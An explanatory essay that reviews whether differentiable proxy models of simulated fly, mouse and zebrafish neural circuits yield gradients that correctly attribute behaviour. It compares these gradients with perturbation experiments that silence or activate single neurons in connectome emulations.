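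The model has only 734 free parameters, because cells of the same type share their values. Each type has a time constant and a resting voltage, and each connected pair of types has a strength per synapse. Lappalainen and colleagues set these parameters by backpropagation, training 50 versions of the network to estimate motion in film clips. They used no recordings of neurons.

They then compared the predictions with recordings from 26 earlier studies. Some fly neurons respond mainly to light increasing and others to light decreasing. Experiments had established the preference of 32 cell types, and the ensemble's median prediction was right for all 32. The version that did best at the task got 30 right. The ensemble also correctly identified the T4 and T5 cells as motion detectors, though for another cell type, Tm4, the best versions predicted the opposite of the real response.

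The disagreements between versions are more worrying for attribution than the errors. Real T4c neurons prefer upward motion. In one group of trained versions, they also preferred upward motion, in a second group they preferred downward motion, and in a third they had no preference. The average task errors were 5.297, 5.316 and 5.357, respectively. The second group was only 0.4% worse at the task than the first, but two of the cell types that inhibit T4c had swapped their preferences for light and dark. Gradients computed in the second group would attribute motion detection to a mechanism that the fly doesn't use.

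Knowing more about the wiring narrows the possibilities. Lappalainen and colleagues showed this in simulation by training networks to recognise handwritten digits, then rebuilding each one from its wiring and its task. When they knew only which neurons were connected, the median correlation between the copy's neurons and the original's was 0.85 if 10% of the possible connections existed and 0.38 if 80% did. When they also had noisy estimates of the connection strengths, the correlation exceeded 0.9 at every connection density. In an emulation, the connection strengths are known exactly.

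### Using the visual model's gradients

Garcia-Duran, Rodriguez-Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Robustness and Efficiency in a Connectome-Constrained Fly Visual System Model*, used this network's gradients to look for its weaknesses. They combined two trained versions into one with accurate motion detectors, and added a small decoder that predicted from the T4 and T5 cells whether an approaching object would hit the fly. A differentiable graphics program drew the object, so they could backpropagate from the decoder's output, through the simulated neurons, to the pattern on the object's surface. By following that gradient, they found patterns that made the decoder miss an imminent collision.

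These patterns seem to exploit a real feature of motion vision, although such patterns often exploit quirks of an artificial network. When a moving pattern switches between bright and dark from one frame to the next, flies and people see it move backwards, an illusion called reverse-phi. The illusion also fooled the model. Both the illusion and the designed patterns reversed a simple measure of motion, the delayed correlation between neighbouring points of the image. Garcia-Duran and colleagues then designed patterns to reverse this measure without using the network. These lowered the model's estimated probability of a collision to about 0.3, while patterns designed to increase the measure left it above 0.8.

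The gradient thus revealed a weakness that the fly is known to share, although nobody showed these particular patterns to flies. Two comparison networks with similar dynamics but without the detailed measured wiring were more robust to almost every disturbance. The comparison used only one trained network per design, so some of these differences may come from chance in training.

### Learning the rules from activity

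When researchers don't know the connection strengths in a network, they can try to learn them from its activity. Allier, Heinrich and colleagues (2026), in *Graph neural networks uncover structure and functions*, did this for simulated networks of 1,000 to 8,000 non-spiking neurons. Their graph neural network, which has one node per neuron and passes messages between nodes, recovered all 64 million connection strengths of the largest network almost perfectly. Its forecasts were good for a few hundred steps but then drifted. For a network of 1,000 neurons, the R² (where 1 is a perfect match) fell from 0.94 at 400 steps to 0.36 at 800.

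The method has since moved to the fly. Allier, Lappalainen and Saalfeld, in *Graph Neural Networks Recover Interpretable Circuit Models from Neural Activity*, ran the central part of the trained visual model, with 13,741 neurons and 434,122 connections, and fitted a graph network to its voltages. The proxy has the form

$$\frac{d\hat v_i}{dt} = f\Big(v_i,\; a_i,\; \sum_j \hat W_{ij}\, g(v_j, a_j)^2,\; I_i\Big)$$

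The function g turns a sender's voltage into a message, and f turns a neuron's voltage, incoming messages and visual input into the rate at which its voltage changes. All neurons share f and g, but each has its own pair of numbers, a, that describes its cell type. The graph network received the voltages, the visual input and the list of which neurons connect during training, and had to learn everything else.

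Allier, Lappalainen and Saalfeld repeated the fit with three levels of random noise in the original simulation. They report the results in *GNN Results* and in two notebooks, *GNN Testing: Evaluating Learned Dynamics* and *GNN Testing: Robustness to Edge Removal*:

| Noise in the training runs | None | Low | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connection strengths (R²) | 0.93 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Time constants (R²) | 0.53 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
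| Resting voltages (R²) | 0.09 | 0.31 | 0.79 |
| Voltages on new videos (correlation) | 0.997 | 0.991 | 0.984 |
| Voltages after pruning (correlation) | 0.932 | 0.945 | 0.971 |

(The project's overview gives 0.98 instead of 0.79 for resting voltages at high noise.) In the last two rows, the proxy started from the first frame, ran on its own predictions, and had to match a simulation without noise. The pruning test deleted a random half of the connections from both the simulation and the proxy, without retraining the proxy.

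The proxy that made the best predictions on new videos had the least accurate parameters and did worst after pruning. Its resting voltages were almost unrelated to the true ones, yet its predictions had a correlation of 0.997 with the simulation. Allier and colleagues warn that "many parameter combinations produce indistinguishable predictions". Noise probably helped because it pushed neurons to voltages the videos alone would not have produced, where wrong parameters give visibly wrong predictions. The gaps between the pruning scores are small compared with the variation between neurons, so they are weaker evidence than the recovered parameters.

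Some of the ambiguity does not affect gradients. If g² doubles and every outgoing connection strength halves, the messages stay the same. Allier and colleagues had to correct for this before comparing the learned strengths with the true ones, but the gradient of an output with respect to a neuron's voltage depends only on the product of g² and the connection strengths. Someone who wants attributions should therefore take gradients through the whole proxy rather than infer importance from its learned weights.

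They also used an AI coding agent to tune about 20 of the method's settings, partly by how well each choice recovered the true parameters. This tuning would be legitimate with an emulation but impossible with recordings from an animal, where the true parameters are unknown. The scores are therefore optimistic for animal data.

### Copying neurons that spike

Allier and colleagues copied a simulation whose neurons sent graded signals rather than spikes, so the proxy had to learn smooth functions from a system that was already smooth apart from kinks. The result is weak evidence of how well the method would handle a spike threshold.

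Work on spiking systems is less advanced. *Self-Supervised Discovery of Neural Circuits in Spatially Patterned Neural Responses* describes a graph network that predicts future spikes while inferring the wiring, with extra nodes for unrecorded neurons. Accurate prediction doesn't guarantee that the inferred wiring is correct. *Latent Graph Learning in Generative Models of Neural Signals* compared learned model weights with the known wiring of simulated circuits and found only modest agreement.

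The closest thing to a proxy for a spiking emulation so far models single cells. Ghafourpour, Zhao and colleagues (2026) imitated detailed simulations of three classes of inhibitory neurons from the human cortex in *Capturing Membrane Dynamics and Spike Timing of Human Neurons at Scale*. Their network takes an injected current and a few measured features of the cell, and produces the whole voltage trace at once. It is up to 3,640 times faster than the simulator, which took about 10 hours to produce 10,000 traces.

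The proxy's voltage error was between 1.7% and 2.7%, but its error in the number of spikes was between 12% and 19%. Spikes take up a small part of a trace, so a proxy can get nearly all of the voltage right and still miscount them. Ghafourpour and colleagues had already given spikes extra weight in training for this reason. The spike count error is more relevant in a network, because voltage below threshold stays inside the cell while each missing or extra spike affects every downstream neuron.

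### Gradients tested in living mice

The best evidence that a smooth proxy's gradients can provide accurate information about spiking neurons comes from mice. In *Inception loops discover what excites neurons most using deep predictive models*, Walker, Sinz and colleagues (2019) studied the primary visual cortex, the first area of cortex to process images, in five awake mice.

1. On the first day, they showed each mouse 5,000 different natural images, each for half a second, and recorded the responses of more than 2,000 neurons.
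2. Overnight, they trained an image network to predict every neuron's response, with corrections for eye movements, pupil size and running.
3. For 150 neurons per mouse, they started from a random image and followed the network's gradient until the predicted response stopped rising.
4. Over the following days, they showed the finished images to the same neurons, along with other images for comparison.

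The designed images contained sharp corners, checkerboards and curved strokes. Textbooks describe these neurons as detectors of oriented edges that respond best to a patch of soft stripes called a Gabor.

| Compared with | Neurons that responded more to the designed image | Significantly more | Significantly less |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best image from a linear model | 569 of 750 | 228 | 10 |
| Best Gabor | 131 of 150 | 93 | 2 |
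| Best natural image, cropped to match | 114 of 150 | 52 | 11 |
| The same natural image, uncropped | 102 of 150 | 62 | 11 |

The comparison with the linear model is the most useful for choosing a proxy. Both models were trained on the same recordings, and each gave a direction in which to change the image. The smooth non-linear model's direction was better for about three-quarters of the neurons. Its gradient also had to be right over many consecutive steps, since an error at one step would carry over to the next, and the search reached images unlike any in the training set.

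There are several reasons to interpret the success rates cautiously. Walker and colleagues chose neurons that responded reliably and that both models predicted reasonably well. All but the first comparison come from a single mouse. The researchers measured calcium, an indirect sign of spiking, and summed it over half a second. This sum changes much more smoothly than a spike train, which is presumably why a smooth model could predict it. The network's internal units don't correspond to neurons in the mouse, so its gradients show which parts of an image matter to a neuron but not which other neurons do.

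Researchers now build much larger models of this kind, often called digital twins. *Foundation model of neural activity predicts response to new stimulus types* (2025) introduced one trained on recordings from about 135,000 neurons in mouse visual cortex. It was built because models trained on natural videos tend to do badly on artificial stimuli. *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields* (2026) used new inception loops to study which changes to an image leave a neuron's response intact. It then applied a digital twin to a mouse whose wiring had also been mapped, and found that neurons tended to tolerate more such changes than the neurons that sent them signals.

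### Fitting a proxy to an emulation

Most of the difficulties in this work come from having to study an animal. Allier, Lappalainen and Saalfeld note in *Robustness to Measurement Noise* that real voltage recordings contain instrument errors that simulated ones don't. Recordings also miss most neurons, and an experimenter gets only a few hours with each mouse. An emulation has none of these problems. Its user can save every voltage and spike, and already has the connection strengths that the graph networks had to recover. The proxy would only have to learn how each type of cell turns its input into output.

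The user can also choose what the proxy should predict. The average firing over many seeds is easier to predict than a single run, because a smooth model can never fit a single run's jumps exactly. If individual runs matter, the user can save each run's random input spikes and give them to the proxy, so that it doesn't have to predict noise. Strong connections remain a problem in both cases, because a proxy may need the timing of spikes to model them, not just the rate.

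An inception loop takes days in a mouse, but in an emulation it would take only as long as the computing. The user could design a stimulus with the proxy's gradient, run it in the emulation, add the result to the training data and repeat. Only the available computing power limits the number of training runs. These can include runs in which the user silences a neuron, drives it or cuts its connections, as well as runs with extra noise, which helped the graph network a lot. A proxy trained only on undisturbed runs can match the emulation's activity closely and still mispredict what happens when someone silences a neuron.

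## Whether a proxy's gradients hold for the system it copies

A proxy's gradients are exact for the proxy, but the user wants to know about the emulation. The usual reason for trusting them has three steps:

1. The proxy predicts the emulation's activity accurately, including on runs that it was not fitted to.
2. A model that predicts a system's activity this well has the same causes at work inside it.
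3. Gradients measure how causes affect an output, so the proxy's gradients describe the emulation.

Comparing runs shows how accurately a proxy predicts the system it copies. If the two also share causes, their gradients should match. But a proxy can predict accurately without sharing the system's causes, even in very simple systems.

Suppose an emulation's output is F = 3x₁, where x₁ is the activity of one neuron. A second neuron, x₂, has no effect on the output, but it shares its input with the first and always fires at the same rate. Now consider the proxy

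$$\hat F = 3x_1 + c\,(x_1 - x_2)$$

In every undisturbed run the bracket is zero, so the proxy predicts the output perfectly for any value of c. Its gradient is 3 + c for the first neuron and −c for the second. If c is −3, the gradient attributes the output entirely to the second neuron, which does nothing. If c is 2, the second neuron appears to suppress the output.

Integrated gradients don't expose the mistake. With both neurons at 1 and a silent baseline, the scores are 3 + c and −c, which sum to 3 for any c. The completeness check compares the sum of the scores with the proxy's output, which is correct. More undisturbed runs don't expose it either, because the two neurons move together in all of them.

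### Two circuits that match until someone silences an area

Sourmpis, Petersen and colleagues (2026), in *Biologically informed cortical models predict optogenetic perturbations*, built a case like this from two brain areas, A and B, that are either both active or both quiet on each trial. In the feedforward version, an outside input activates A with probability p₀, and A always activates B. In the recurrent version, each area gets its own outside input with probability p₁, and whichever area becomes active activates the other. Both areas are then active unless both inputs fail, so the two versions produce the same statistics if

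$$1-(1-p_1)^2 = p_0$$

For p₀ = 0.5, p₁ is about 0.29. No number of recorded trials can distinguish the two versions, but silencing B can. Area A then stays active on 50% of trials in the feedforward version and drops to about 29% in the recurrent one.

They then built the same pair of circuits from spiking neurons, with 250 in each area. The feedforward circuit had no connections from B back to A. The trial-averaged activity of the two circuits never differed by more than about half a spike per second, and in both circuits A responded to the stimulus (a "hit") on about half the trials. Silencing B changed the hit rate by only 3 percentage points in the recurrent circuit and not at all in the feedforward one, so the contrast was much weaker than in the abstract version.

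Sourmpis and colleagues tested whether networks fitted to undisturbed activity would predict the effect of disturbing B. They recorded 2,000 trials from each circuit and used half for fitting. One kind of proxy was a standard sigmoid network, in which each unit's output is a smooth S-shaped function of its input and any unit can excite or inhibit any other. The other was a spiking network with biological constraints. Each neuron either excited all its targets or inhibited all of them (Dale's law), inhibitory neurons connected only within their own area, and the fitting penalised connections between areas to keep them sparse.

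The sigmoid networks fitted the undisturbed test trials slightly better than the constrained networks did, but when B was silenced they produced a hit on every trial. Averaged over both circuits, and over silencing and activating B, they mispredicted the change in hit rate by 48.5 percentage points, compared with 7 for the constrained networks.

Sourmpis and colleagues removed the constraints one at a time to find out which were responsible. The table shows the distance between each network's activity in area A and the original circuit's (lower is better), with 95% confidence intervals.

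| Network | Feedforward, undisturbed | Feedforward, B disturbed | Recurrent, undisturbed | Recurrent, B disturbed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constrained, spiking | 0.19 | 0.25 ± 0.09 | 0.18 | 0.28 ± 0.13 |
| Standard sigmoid | 0.16 | 1.15 ± 1.07 | 0.17 | 1.22 ± 0.64 |
| Without fixed signs | 0.18 | 0.86 ± 0.23 | 0.18 | 2.21 ± 1.60 |
| With long-range inhibition | 0.20 | 0.54 ± 0.42 | 0.18 | 1.19 ± 0.91 |
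| Without sparsity | 0.20 | 1.37 ± 1.42 | 0.19 | 0.19 ± 0.13 |
| Without spikes | 0.17 | 0.19 ± 0.04 | 0.18 | 0.46 ± 0.19 |

The undisturbed scores differ little, all lying between 0.16 and 0.20, and someone choosing a proxy by fit would have picked the sigmoid network. Fixed signs and local inhibition made the most difference. Sourmpis and colleagues explain that the disturbance silences an area by driving its inhibitory neurons. If some of those neurons have excitatory connections in the fitted network, or inhibitory connections that reach into A, the first effect of the disturbance is already wrong.

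The network without spikes predicted the disturbed activity about as well as the spiking network did, with no significant difference between them (p = 0.31). This is encouraging for differentiable proxies, because the network without spikes is a smooth model, with the right signs and local inhibition, that copies a spiking circuit. Sourmpis and colleagues suspect that spikes would matter more for disturbances that are brief or confined to a few neurons, since theirs drove a whole population for tens of milliseconds. Spikes also seemed to help the fitted networks reflect whether B had a direct connection back to A, although this was judged by eye.

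The constrained networks did have an advantage, because Sourmpis and colleagues had built the original circuits under the same rules, so the constraints were certain to be true. But someone copying an emulation has the same advantage, since the emulation's wiring gives the sign and destination of every connection.

### The same test on mice

The second test used recordings from mice that had learned to lick a spout after a whisker was touched. A one-second delay separated the touch from a tone that cued the mouse to respond. Sourmpis and colleagues fitted their networks to 1,500 neurons, 250 from each of six areas of cortex, and to the movement of the jaw. In other sessions, experimenters had used optogenetics, which uses light to switch on neurons that carry light-sensitive channels, to silence one area at a time. They silenced it during the touch, the delay or the response, and recorded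 how often the mice licked.

The sigmoid networks again fitted the undisturbed trials better than the constrained networks did, with a distance of 0.62 against 0.76. But they mispredicted the change in licking by 21 percentage points on average, compared with 16 for the constrained networks (p = 0.014). Fixed signs and local inhibition again explained most of the improvement.

The gap is far smaller than in the artificial circuits, but 16 points is still a large error. The constrained networks were accurate for three areas, including the first to receive the touch signal and the one that controls the tongue and jaw, but underestimated the effect of silencing the other three. Sourmpis and colleagues set the strength of the simulated light to the level at which their own model best reproduced the recorded licking, which may have made the model look more accurate than it is. The mouse data are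 therefore better evidence of which kind of network is more accurate than of whether either can be trusted.

### Comparing the derivatives themselves

A proxy that mispredicts the effects of silencing probably has wrong gradients too, but silencing is a much larger change than the small ones gradients describe. Checking the gradients directly requires a system whose true derivatives are known. In *Discovering Mechanistic Models of Neural Activity*, Lueckmann, Jain and Januszewski (2026) used a simulated zebrafish larva that turns and swims in response to moving stripes. They copied a part of its brain that has 36 units with smooth responses, so they could compute the derivative of each unit's activity with respect to every other's and compare it with the proxy's.

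A language model wrote the proxies as short programs and kept improving the ones that predicted best. In one search it had no information about the circuit. In the other it had a description of the circuit's layout, including which connections existed but not their strengths or signs. These are the results for the best proxy from each search:

| | Without the wiring | With the wiring |
|---|---|---|
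| Prediction error, familiar stimuli | 0.00005 | 0.00001 |
| Prediction error, new stimulus | 0.140 | 0.00027 |
| Error in the derivatives | 8.33 | 0.26 |

Both proxies were nearly perfect on familiar stimuli, where activity ranges from 0 to 1, but the derivatives of the proxy without the wiring were more than 30 times further from the truth. In the real circuit, one group of neurons drives a second group, whose members don't connect to one another. The proxy without the wiring modeled the second group as driving itself. This still predicts activity well because the first group's activity changes slowly, so the second group's recent activity is a good guide to its present activity. An attribution from this proxy would have credited the wrong group. The proxy with the wiring also correctly learned, from activity alone, which connections were excitatory and which were inhibitory.

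Testing on a new stimulus revealed the problem with the best proxy from the search without wiring, but such a test does not reliably detect wrong derivatives. Among the top 50 proxies from that search, the median error on the new stimulus was only 0.008, which many people would accept, but the median error in the derivatives was 7.58.

Lueckmann and colleagues also found that the true circuit can rank last on fit. When they withheld the visual input, it predicted activity less accurately than a trivial model in which activity stays the same, because the circuit's activity dies away without input. This is another reason to give a proxy the emulation's saved inputs.

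A similar gap appears in models of single cells. Zang, Hao and Cai (2026), in *Retracing Hodgkin and Huxley*, fitted models to the simulated current and voltage of a Hodgkin–Huxley neuron, then tried to recover from them the neuron's hidden variables, which describe how far its channels are open. From a model with three internal variables, a simple decoder recovered the hidden ones almost perfectly (R² of 0.995) under the kinds of stimulation used in fitting, but poorly (0.38) under new ones. In experiments that held the voltage at chosen values, the decoder recovered even the fastest variable with an R² above 0.99, but that variable changed at a different rate in the model than in the true equations.

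This is partly because, if a variable relaxes with time constant τ, an error e in its value adds an error of e/τ to its rate of change. For a τ of 0.1 milliseconds, an error of 0.01 becomes an error of 0.1 per millisecond. A backward sweep through such a model differentiates the learned rates, so its gradients can be wrong even where the values look right.

### Moving a simulated jaw

Sourmpis and colleagues also tested whether gradients can pick out the neurons that control a behaviour. They took the networks fitted to the mouse recordings and defined the output Y as the total movement of the jaw in a trial. If the input to neuron i at time t changes by a small amount Δu, the gradient predicts a change in movement of

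$$\Delta Y \approx \sum_{i,t} \frac{\partial Y}{\partial u_i^t}\,\Delta u_i^t$$

where the sum runs over the neurons and moments that the experimenter stimulates. The test went as follows.

1. Run a trial and compute the gradient of Y for every neuron and moment.
2. In each window of 100 milliseconds, pick the 20 neurons with the highest gradients or the 20 with the lowest.
3. Rerun the trial with the same seed, stimulating only those neurons in that window.
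4. Compare the jaw movement with the original, and with the result of stimulating 20 random neurons.

Stimulating the neurons with the highest gradients increased the movement, and stimulating those with the lowest reduced it. The formula is strictly valid only for the smooth networks, but the test also worked in a spiking network with surrogate gradients. This is useful evidence for surrogates, whose signs aren't guaranteed to be correct in deep networks. But it is limited because the test used only the two ends of a ranking of 1,500 neurons. The extreme scores could be right on average while many in the middle have the wrong sign or size.

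The test was entirely simulated, and the gradients came from the same network that received the stimulation. It therefore shows that a gradient's predictions can hold for a finite perturbation, but not that a proxy's gradients hold for the system it was fitted to.

A second experiment came closer to testing this, using one network in place of the animal. 100 milliseconds before the decision, a program found the most similar trial in a bank of trials simulated in advance and used that trial's gradients to choose which neurons to stimulate. This moved the jaw in the intended direction. But the network replacing the animal was itself one of the constrained networks, and Sourmpis and colleagues assumed that the model supplying the gradients already fitted it well. They describe the version with a living mouse as speculative. Work on living animals has got as far as predicting the effects of stimulation.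 In *Model-Guided Microstimulation Steers Primate Visual Behavior* (2025), a model's predictions correlated with the changes in behaviour that electrical stimulation of the visual cortex produced.

### How much the wiring leaves open

In the zebrafish test, knowing which connections exist was enough to repair the derivatives, but wiring isn't always so informative. Lappalainen and colleagues tested their model of the fly's visual system with the full wiring but random cell properties and synapse strengths. It still predicted accurately which cells respond more strongly to light and which to dark, but it predicted poorly which cells detect motion and in what direction. The grid-cell study *Inferring circuit mechanisms from sparse neural recording and global perturbation* points out that a wiring diagram may also not show whether a circuit produces a pattern of activity itself or inherits it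 from elsewhere, because feedforward and recurrent models can have similar connections among the recorded cells.

Conversely, a network's activity may not determine its connection strengths. *Degeneracy Explains Diversity in Interneuronal Regulation of Pattern Separation* describes four models of a circuit in the hippocampus whose main cells had similar activity and did their task about equally well, despite extremely different connection strengths. In one model, an entire class of neurons, the mossy cells, never fired, so silencing them would have no effect there, though it might in the others.

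Beiran and Litwin-Kumar (2025), in *Predicting neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks*, worked out how many neurons must be recorded to predict the activity of the rest. One network, the teacher, stood in for the brain. A second, the student, had the teacher's wiring but not the properties of its individual neurons, such as how strongly each responds to input. The researchers adjusted these properties in the student until it reproduced the activity of a few of the teacher's neurons, then checked its predictions for the others. Two of the teachers used real fly wiring, one from a larva's movement circuit and the other from the adult circuit that tracks heading.

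A small number of recorded neurons was enough to predict the others well above chance. The number needed depends on the dimensionality of the activity, not the size of the network. If the activity is always a mixture of the same five patterns, its dimensionality is five, and predicting it takes about as many recorded neurons in a network of 1,000 as in one of 10,000. Without the wiring, the student failed to predict the unrecorded neurons.

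These results are encouraging for brains with a wiring diagram, but they again show only that the student predicts activity. Low dimensionality also means that the activity of many neurons rises and falls together, so a proxy can shift credit between them without losing accuracy. The wiring limits how far it can do so, but these results don't show how much the gradients could still vary.

Recording too few neurons can also produce a model with the wrong mechanism. In *Partial observation can induce mechanistic mismatches in data-constrained RNNs*, Qian, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues (2024) fitted models to some of the neurons in simulated memory circuits. One circuit held a memory by settling into any of a continuous line of stable states, and another by passing activity along a chain. Values around 1 on a standard score had previously counted as evidence of a line of stable states. The model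 of the first circuit scored 6.67 and the model of the second scored 6.13, so the second model had a line of stable states that its circuit lacked.

A proxy of an emulation can avoid most of these problems, but the risk returns if the user leaves out the known wiring or copies only some of the neurons to reduce computation.

### Fitting and testing on perturbed runs

The best reply to the two-circuit example is that an emulation can supply the missing data. Sourmpis and colleagues deliberately left disturbed trials out of the fitting, and a reviewer of their paper, *Biologically informed cortical models predict optogenetic perturbations*, suggested that including some might improve predictions for others.

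The toy proxy from the start of this section shows why disturbed runs should help. If the first neuron is silenced and the second stays at 1, the emulation outputs 0 and the proxy outputs −c, so matching this single run requires c to be zero. *Perturbational Validity for Foundation Models of Brain Dynamics* (2026) reports a similar benefit in a simple simulated system with two stable states. Models pretrained on disturbed runs needed only a few examples from a new individual to predict how it would respond to interventions, and the advantage remained when the comparison models had seen an equally wide range of activity. The paper recommends testing models on perturbations withheld from the fitting.

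Suppose a user tests the proxy on 300 randomly drawn perturbations that were kept out of the fitting, and it predicts all of them to within a chosen tolerance. If the proxy would fail on 1% or more of all such perturbations, the chance of seeing no failures would be at most 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. The user can therefore be fairly confident that it would fail on fewer than 1%. This reasoning requires no assumptions about how the proxy works inside, but it applies only to perturbations of the kind the user sampled.

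Most neurons in the fly emulations are silent, and silencing a neuron that is already silent changes nothing, so the choice of sample matters a great deal. If only one neuron in 200 affects the output, a useless proxy that always predicts "no change" will be right 99.5% of the time and has about a 22% chance of passing the test above. The sample should therefore favour neurons that are active or close to firing, and the proxy should have to beat the "no change" prediction by a clear margin.

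The test also depends on when the model's input ends. *BrainDyn* (2026) describes a demanding test in which models fitted only to undisturbed activity from simulated networks had to predict disturbed runs. But their input included the first moments after the disturbance, which showed how the response began. For attribution, the proxy should have to predict the response from only the undisturbed state and a description of the disturbance.

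Passing a silencing test also doesn't show that a proxy's gradients are right. Suppose a neuron's activity can vary from 0 to 1, and silencing it from 1 lowers the output from 1 to 0. A proxy whose output rises in a straight line predicts this correctly, and so does one whose output rises steeply and then levels off. At full activity, the gradient is 1 in the first proxy and nearly 0 in the second. To test gradients, the user has to make small changes to the emulation, such as slightly increasing the drive to a few neurons, and average its response over many seeds.

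Nobody can run every perturbation, so it makes sense to choose the most informative ones. Zang and colleagues ranked possible experiments on their simulated neuron partly by how much two fitted models' predictions differed, and used the ranking to choose three more kinds of stimulation. The same method would work with proxies of an emulation. The user could fit several proxies from different random starting points, compare their gradients, and perturb the neurons whose scores differ most. Large differences show that the data don't determine those scores, but agreement is weaker evidence that the scores are right, because proxies of the same design can share an error, as the 50 zebrafish proxies with almost equally bad derivatives did.

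## Silencing and activating neurons one at a time

Anyone who can perturb an emulation to check a proxy can also skip the proxy and use the perturbation itself as the attribution. This takes two runs of the simulation, one unchanged and one with a change to a single neuron. If F is the output to explain, such as the number of times a motor neuron fires in one second, the effect of changing neuron i is

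$$\Delta_i = F(\text{neuron } i \text{ changed}) - F(\text{unchanged})$$

Both runs should use the same seed, so that any difference between them comes from the change to neuron i. A single seed may be unrepresentative, especially in a chaotic network, so the user normally averages the difference over many seeds.

The formula contains no derivative, so F need not be smooth. For the 170-synapse connection in the fly model, the exact gradient wrongly implied that removing the connection would only delay the spike. Deleting the connection and rerunning the simulation eliminates the spike, so the effect is −1.

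### Necessity, sufficiency and small changes

Neuroscientists call a neuron necessary for a network's response to a stimulus if silencing it removes or weakens the response, and sufficient if activating it alone, without the stimulus, produces the response.

The computer scientist Judea Pearl gave both words a precise meaning. *Causal attribution from retrospective data in Canada's woodland caribou system*, an ecology paper, states Pearl's definitions for a cause X and an outcome Y that are each either present (1) or absent (0):

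$$\text{PN} = P(Y_0 = 0 \mid X=1,\,Y=1), \qquad \text{PS} = P(Y_1 = 1 \mid X=0,\,Y=0)$$

Y₀ is the outcome that would have occurred without the cause, and Y₁ the outcome with it. PN, the probability of necessity, is calculated over cases where both cause and outcome were present, and PS, the probability of sufficiency, over cases where both were absent. The user of an emulation can observe what would have happened by rerunning the same seed with the cause changed, whereas ecologists have to estimate it because they can't replay a year in a forest. If an upstream neuron and a motor neuron both fire in all 30 runs with sugar, and silencing the upstream neuron stops the motor neuron in 12 of them, PN is 12/30, or 0.4.

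A neuron can be necessary without being sufficient, and the other way round. Suppose neurons A and B each send one spike at the same moment to a resting neuron in the fly model, which fires if the active connections have at least 162 synapses between them:

| Synapses from A and B | Silence A | Activate A alone | Add one synapse to A's connection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 and 100 | Spike disappears | No spike | No change |
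| 170 and 170 | Spike remains | Spike | No change |
| 170 and 50 | Spike disappears | Spike | No change |

Neuron A is necessary in the first row, sufficient in the second and both in the third. The last column shows the kind of change that a gradient describes, and it doesn't distinguish the rows.

The results also depend on the state of the rest of the system. The neuroscientist Grace Lindsay points out in The Transmitter's *Claims of necessity and sufficiency are not well suited for the study* that a brain area can't produce a mouse's cry without lungs or suitable activity in downstream circuits. Lindsay calls sufficiency "always a conditional claim". Anderson and Sternberg (2019), in *A myopic view of "necessity and sufficiency"*, defend the phrase as shorthand for the results of different kinds of experiment. I think the shorthand is harmless in an emulation if the user states the conditions,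 which is easy because the user set them.

### The 200 neurons most responsive to sugar

The fullest example comes from the fly model of Shiu and colleagues, which has 127,400 LIF neurons and one free parameter. A hungry fly that tastes sugar extends its proboscis, the tube it feeds through. As the output to explain, Shiu and colleagues chose the firing of MN9, the motor neuron that lifts the proboscis's largest segment, the rostrum.

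1. They drove the sugar-sensing neurons on one side of the head at rates between 10 and 200 spikes a second and recorded which neurons fired. At the lowest rate 45 neurons responded, and at the highest rate 455 did.
2. They took the 200 most active neurons, drove each one in turn at 25 to 200 spikes a second, and checked whether MN9 fired.
3. They went back to driving the sugar-sensing neurons, now at eight rates from 50 to 120 spikes a second, and silenced each of the 200 neurons in turn by deleting all its output.
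4. They counted a neuron as necessary if silencing it cut MN9's firing to 80% of normal or less at any of the eight rates.

This identified 47 neurons that respond to sugar and are sufficient to make MN9 fire, 14 of which are also necessary. Silencing usually had the largest effect when the sugar input was weak, which Shiu and colleagues take to mean that the circuit is more redundant when the input is strong.

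To check that the response depended on the fly's wiring, they shuffled the connection strengths at random while keeping the same overall set of strengths. Driving the sugar-sensing neurons at 100 spikes a second made MN9 fire in every run with the real wiring, but in only 1 of 100 shuffled versions. This shows that the response doesn't arise in almost any network with similar strengths. But the test is fairly easy to pass, because random shuffling destroys all the fly's pathways at once, so it can't confirm that the 14 neurons are the right ones.

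### Comparing the predictions with living flies

Shiu and colleagues compared their model with experiments on real flies. Earlier work had identified ten types of neuron that respond to sugar and are sufficient for extending the proboscis. The model correctly predicted that all ten respond to sugar, and that eight of them activate MN9. Five of the ten are also necessary for the fly to extend its proboscis. Silencing three of these five in the model cut MN9's firing by more than 20%, and silencing a fourth cut it by a smaller but statistically significant amount.

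These ten types were already known to matter, so testing less selectively chosen types was more demanding. Shiu and colleagues used a collection of fly lines that each give access to one cell type in the brain's feeding region, and located 106 of these types in the wiring diagram. They activated each type with light in ten flies and watched whether the rostrum moved. In the model, they drove the same cells at 50 spikes a second.

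| | Flies extended the rostrum | Flies did not |
|---|---|---|
| Model predicted that MN9 would fire | 10 types | 1 type |
| Model predicted that it would not | 4 types | 91 types |

The model was right about 101 of the 106 types, or 95%, but always predicting "no movement" would have been right about 92 of them. The 95% is therefore less informative than the model's record on the 11 types it predicted would move the rostrum. Ten of them did, whereas 11 types picked at random would have included one or two that did. The model missed 4 of the 14 types that moved the rostrum. Without this screen, the model's accuracy over all the predictions that Shiu and colleagues tested drops from 91% to 84%.

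Activating a neuron tests only whether it is sufficient for a response. To test the model's predictions about which neurons are necessary, the researchers repeated the simulated silencing with water-sensing neurons as the input, then used light to silence eleven types of neuron in thirsty flies. The model had predicted that silencing six of these types would weaken the response to water, and five did. It had predicted no such effect for the other five, and was right about four. Eleven is a small sample, but this is the most direct evidence that silencing neurons in an emulation can identify the ones that an animal needs.

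### Inhibitory neurons in a silent brain

The model's failures were not random. Shiu and colleagues trace them largely to inhibitory neurons and to neurons that release slow chemical signals.

Activating the Phantom cells makes a living fly extend its proboscis, but in the model it has no effect on MN9. Phantom is probably inhibitory. It connects strongly to another inhibitory neuron, Scapula, which connects to Roundup, an excitatory neuron just upstream of MN9. Shiu and colleagues suspect that Scapula normally suppresses Roundup in the fly, and that inhibiting Scapula lets Roundup fire. In the model, Scapula is already silent, so inhibiting it changes nothing.

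Almost all of the model's neurons stay silent during an experiment. *Neuromorphic Simulation of Drosophila Melanogaster Brain Connectome on Loihi 2* (2025) describes a version of the sugar experiment run on one of Intel's brain-inspired chips. The neurons that fired averaged about 30 spikes a second, but the average over the whole network was about 0.1, so roughly one neuron in 300 was active.

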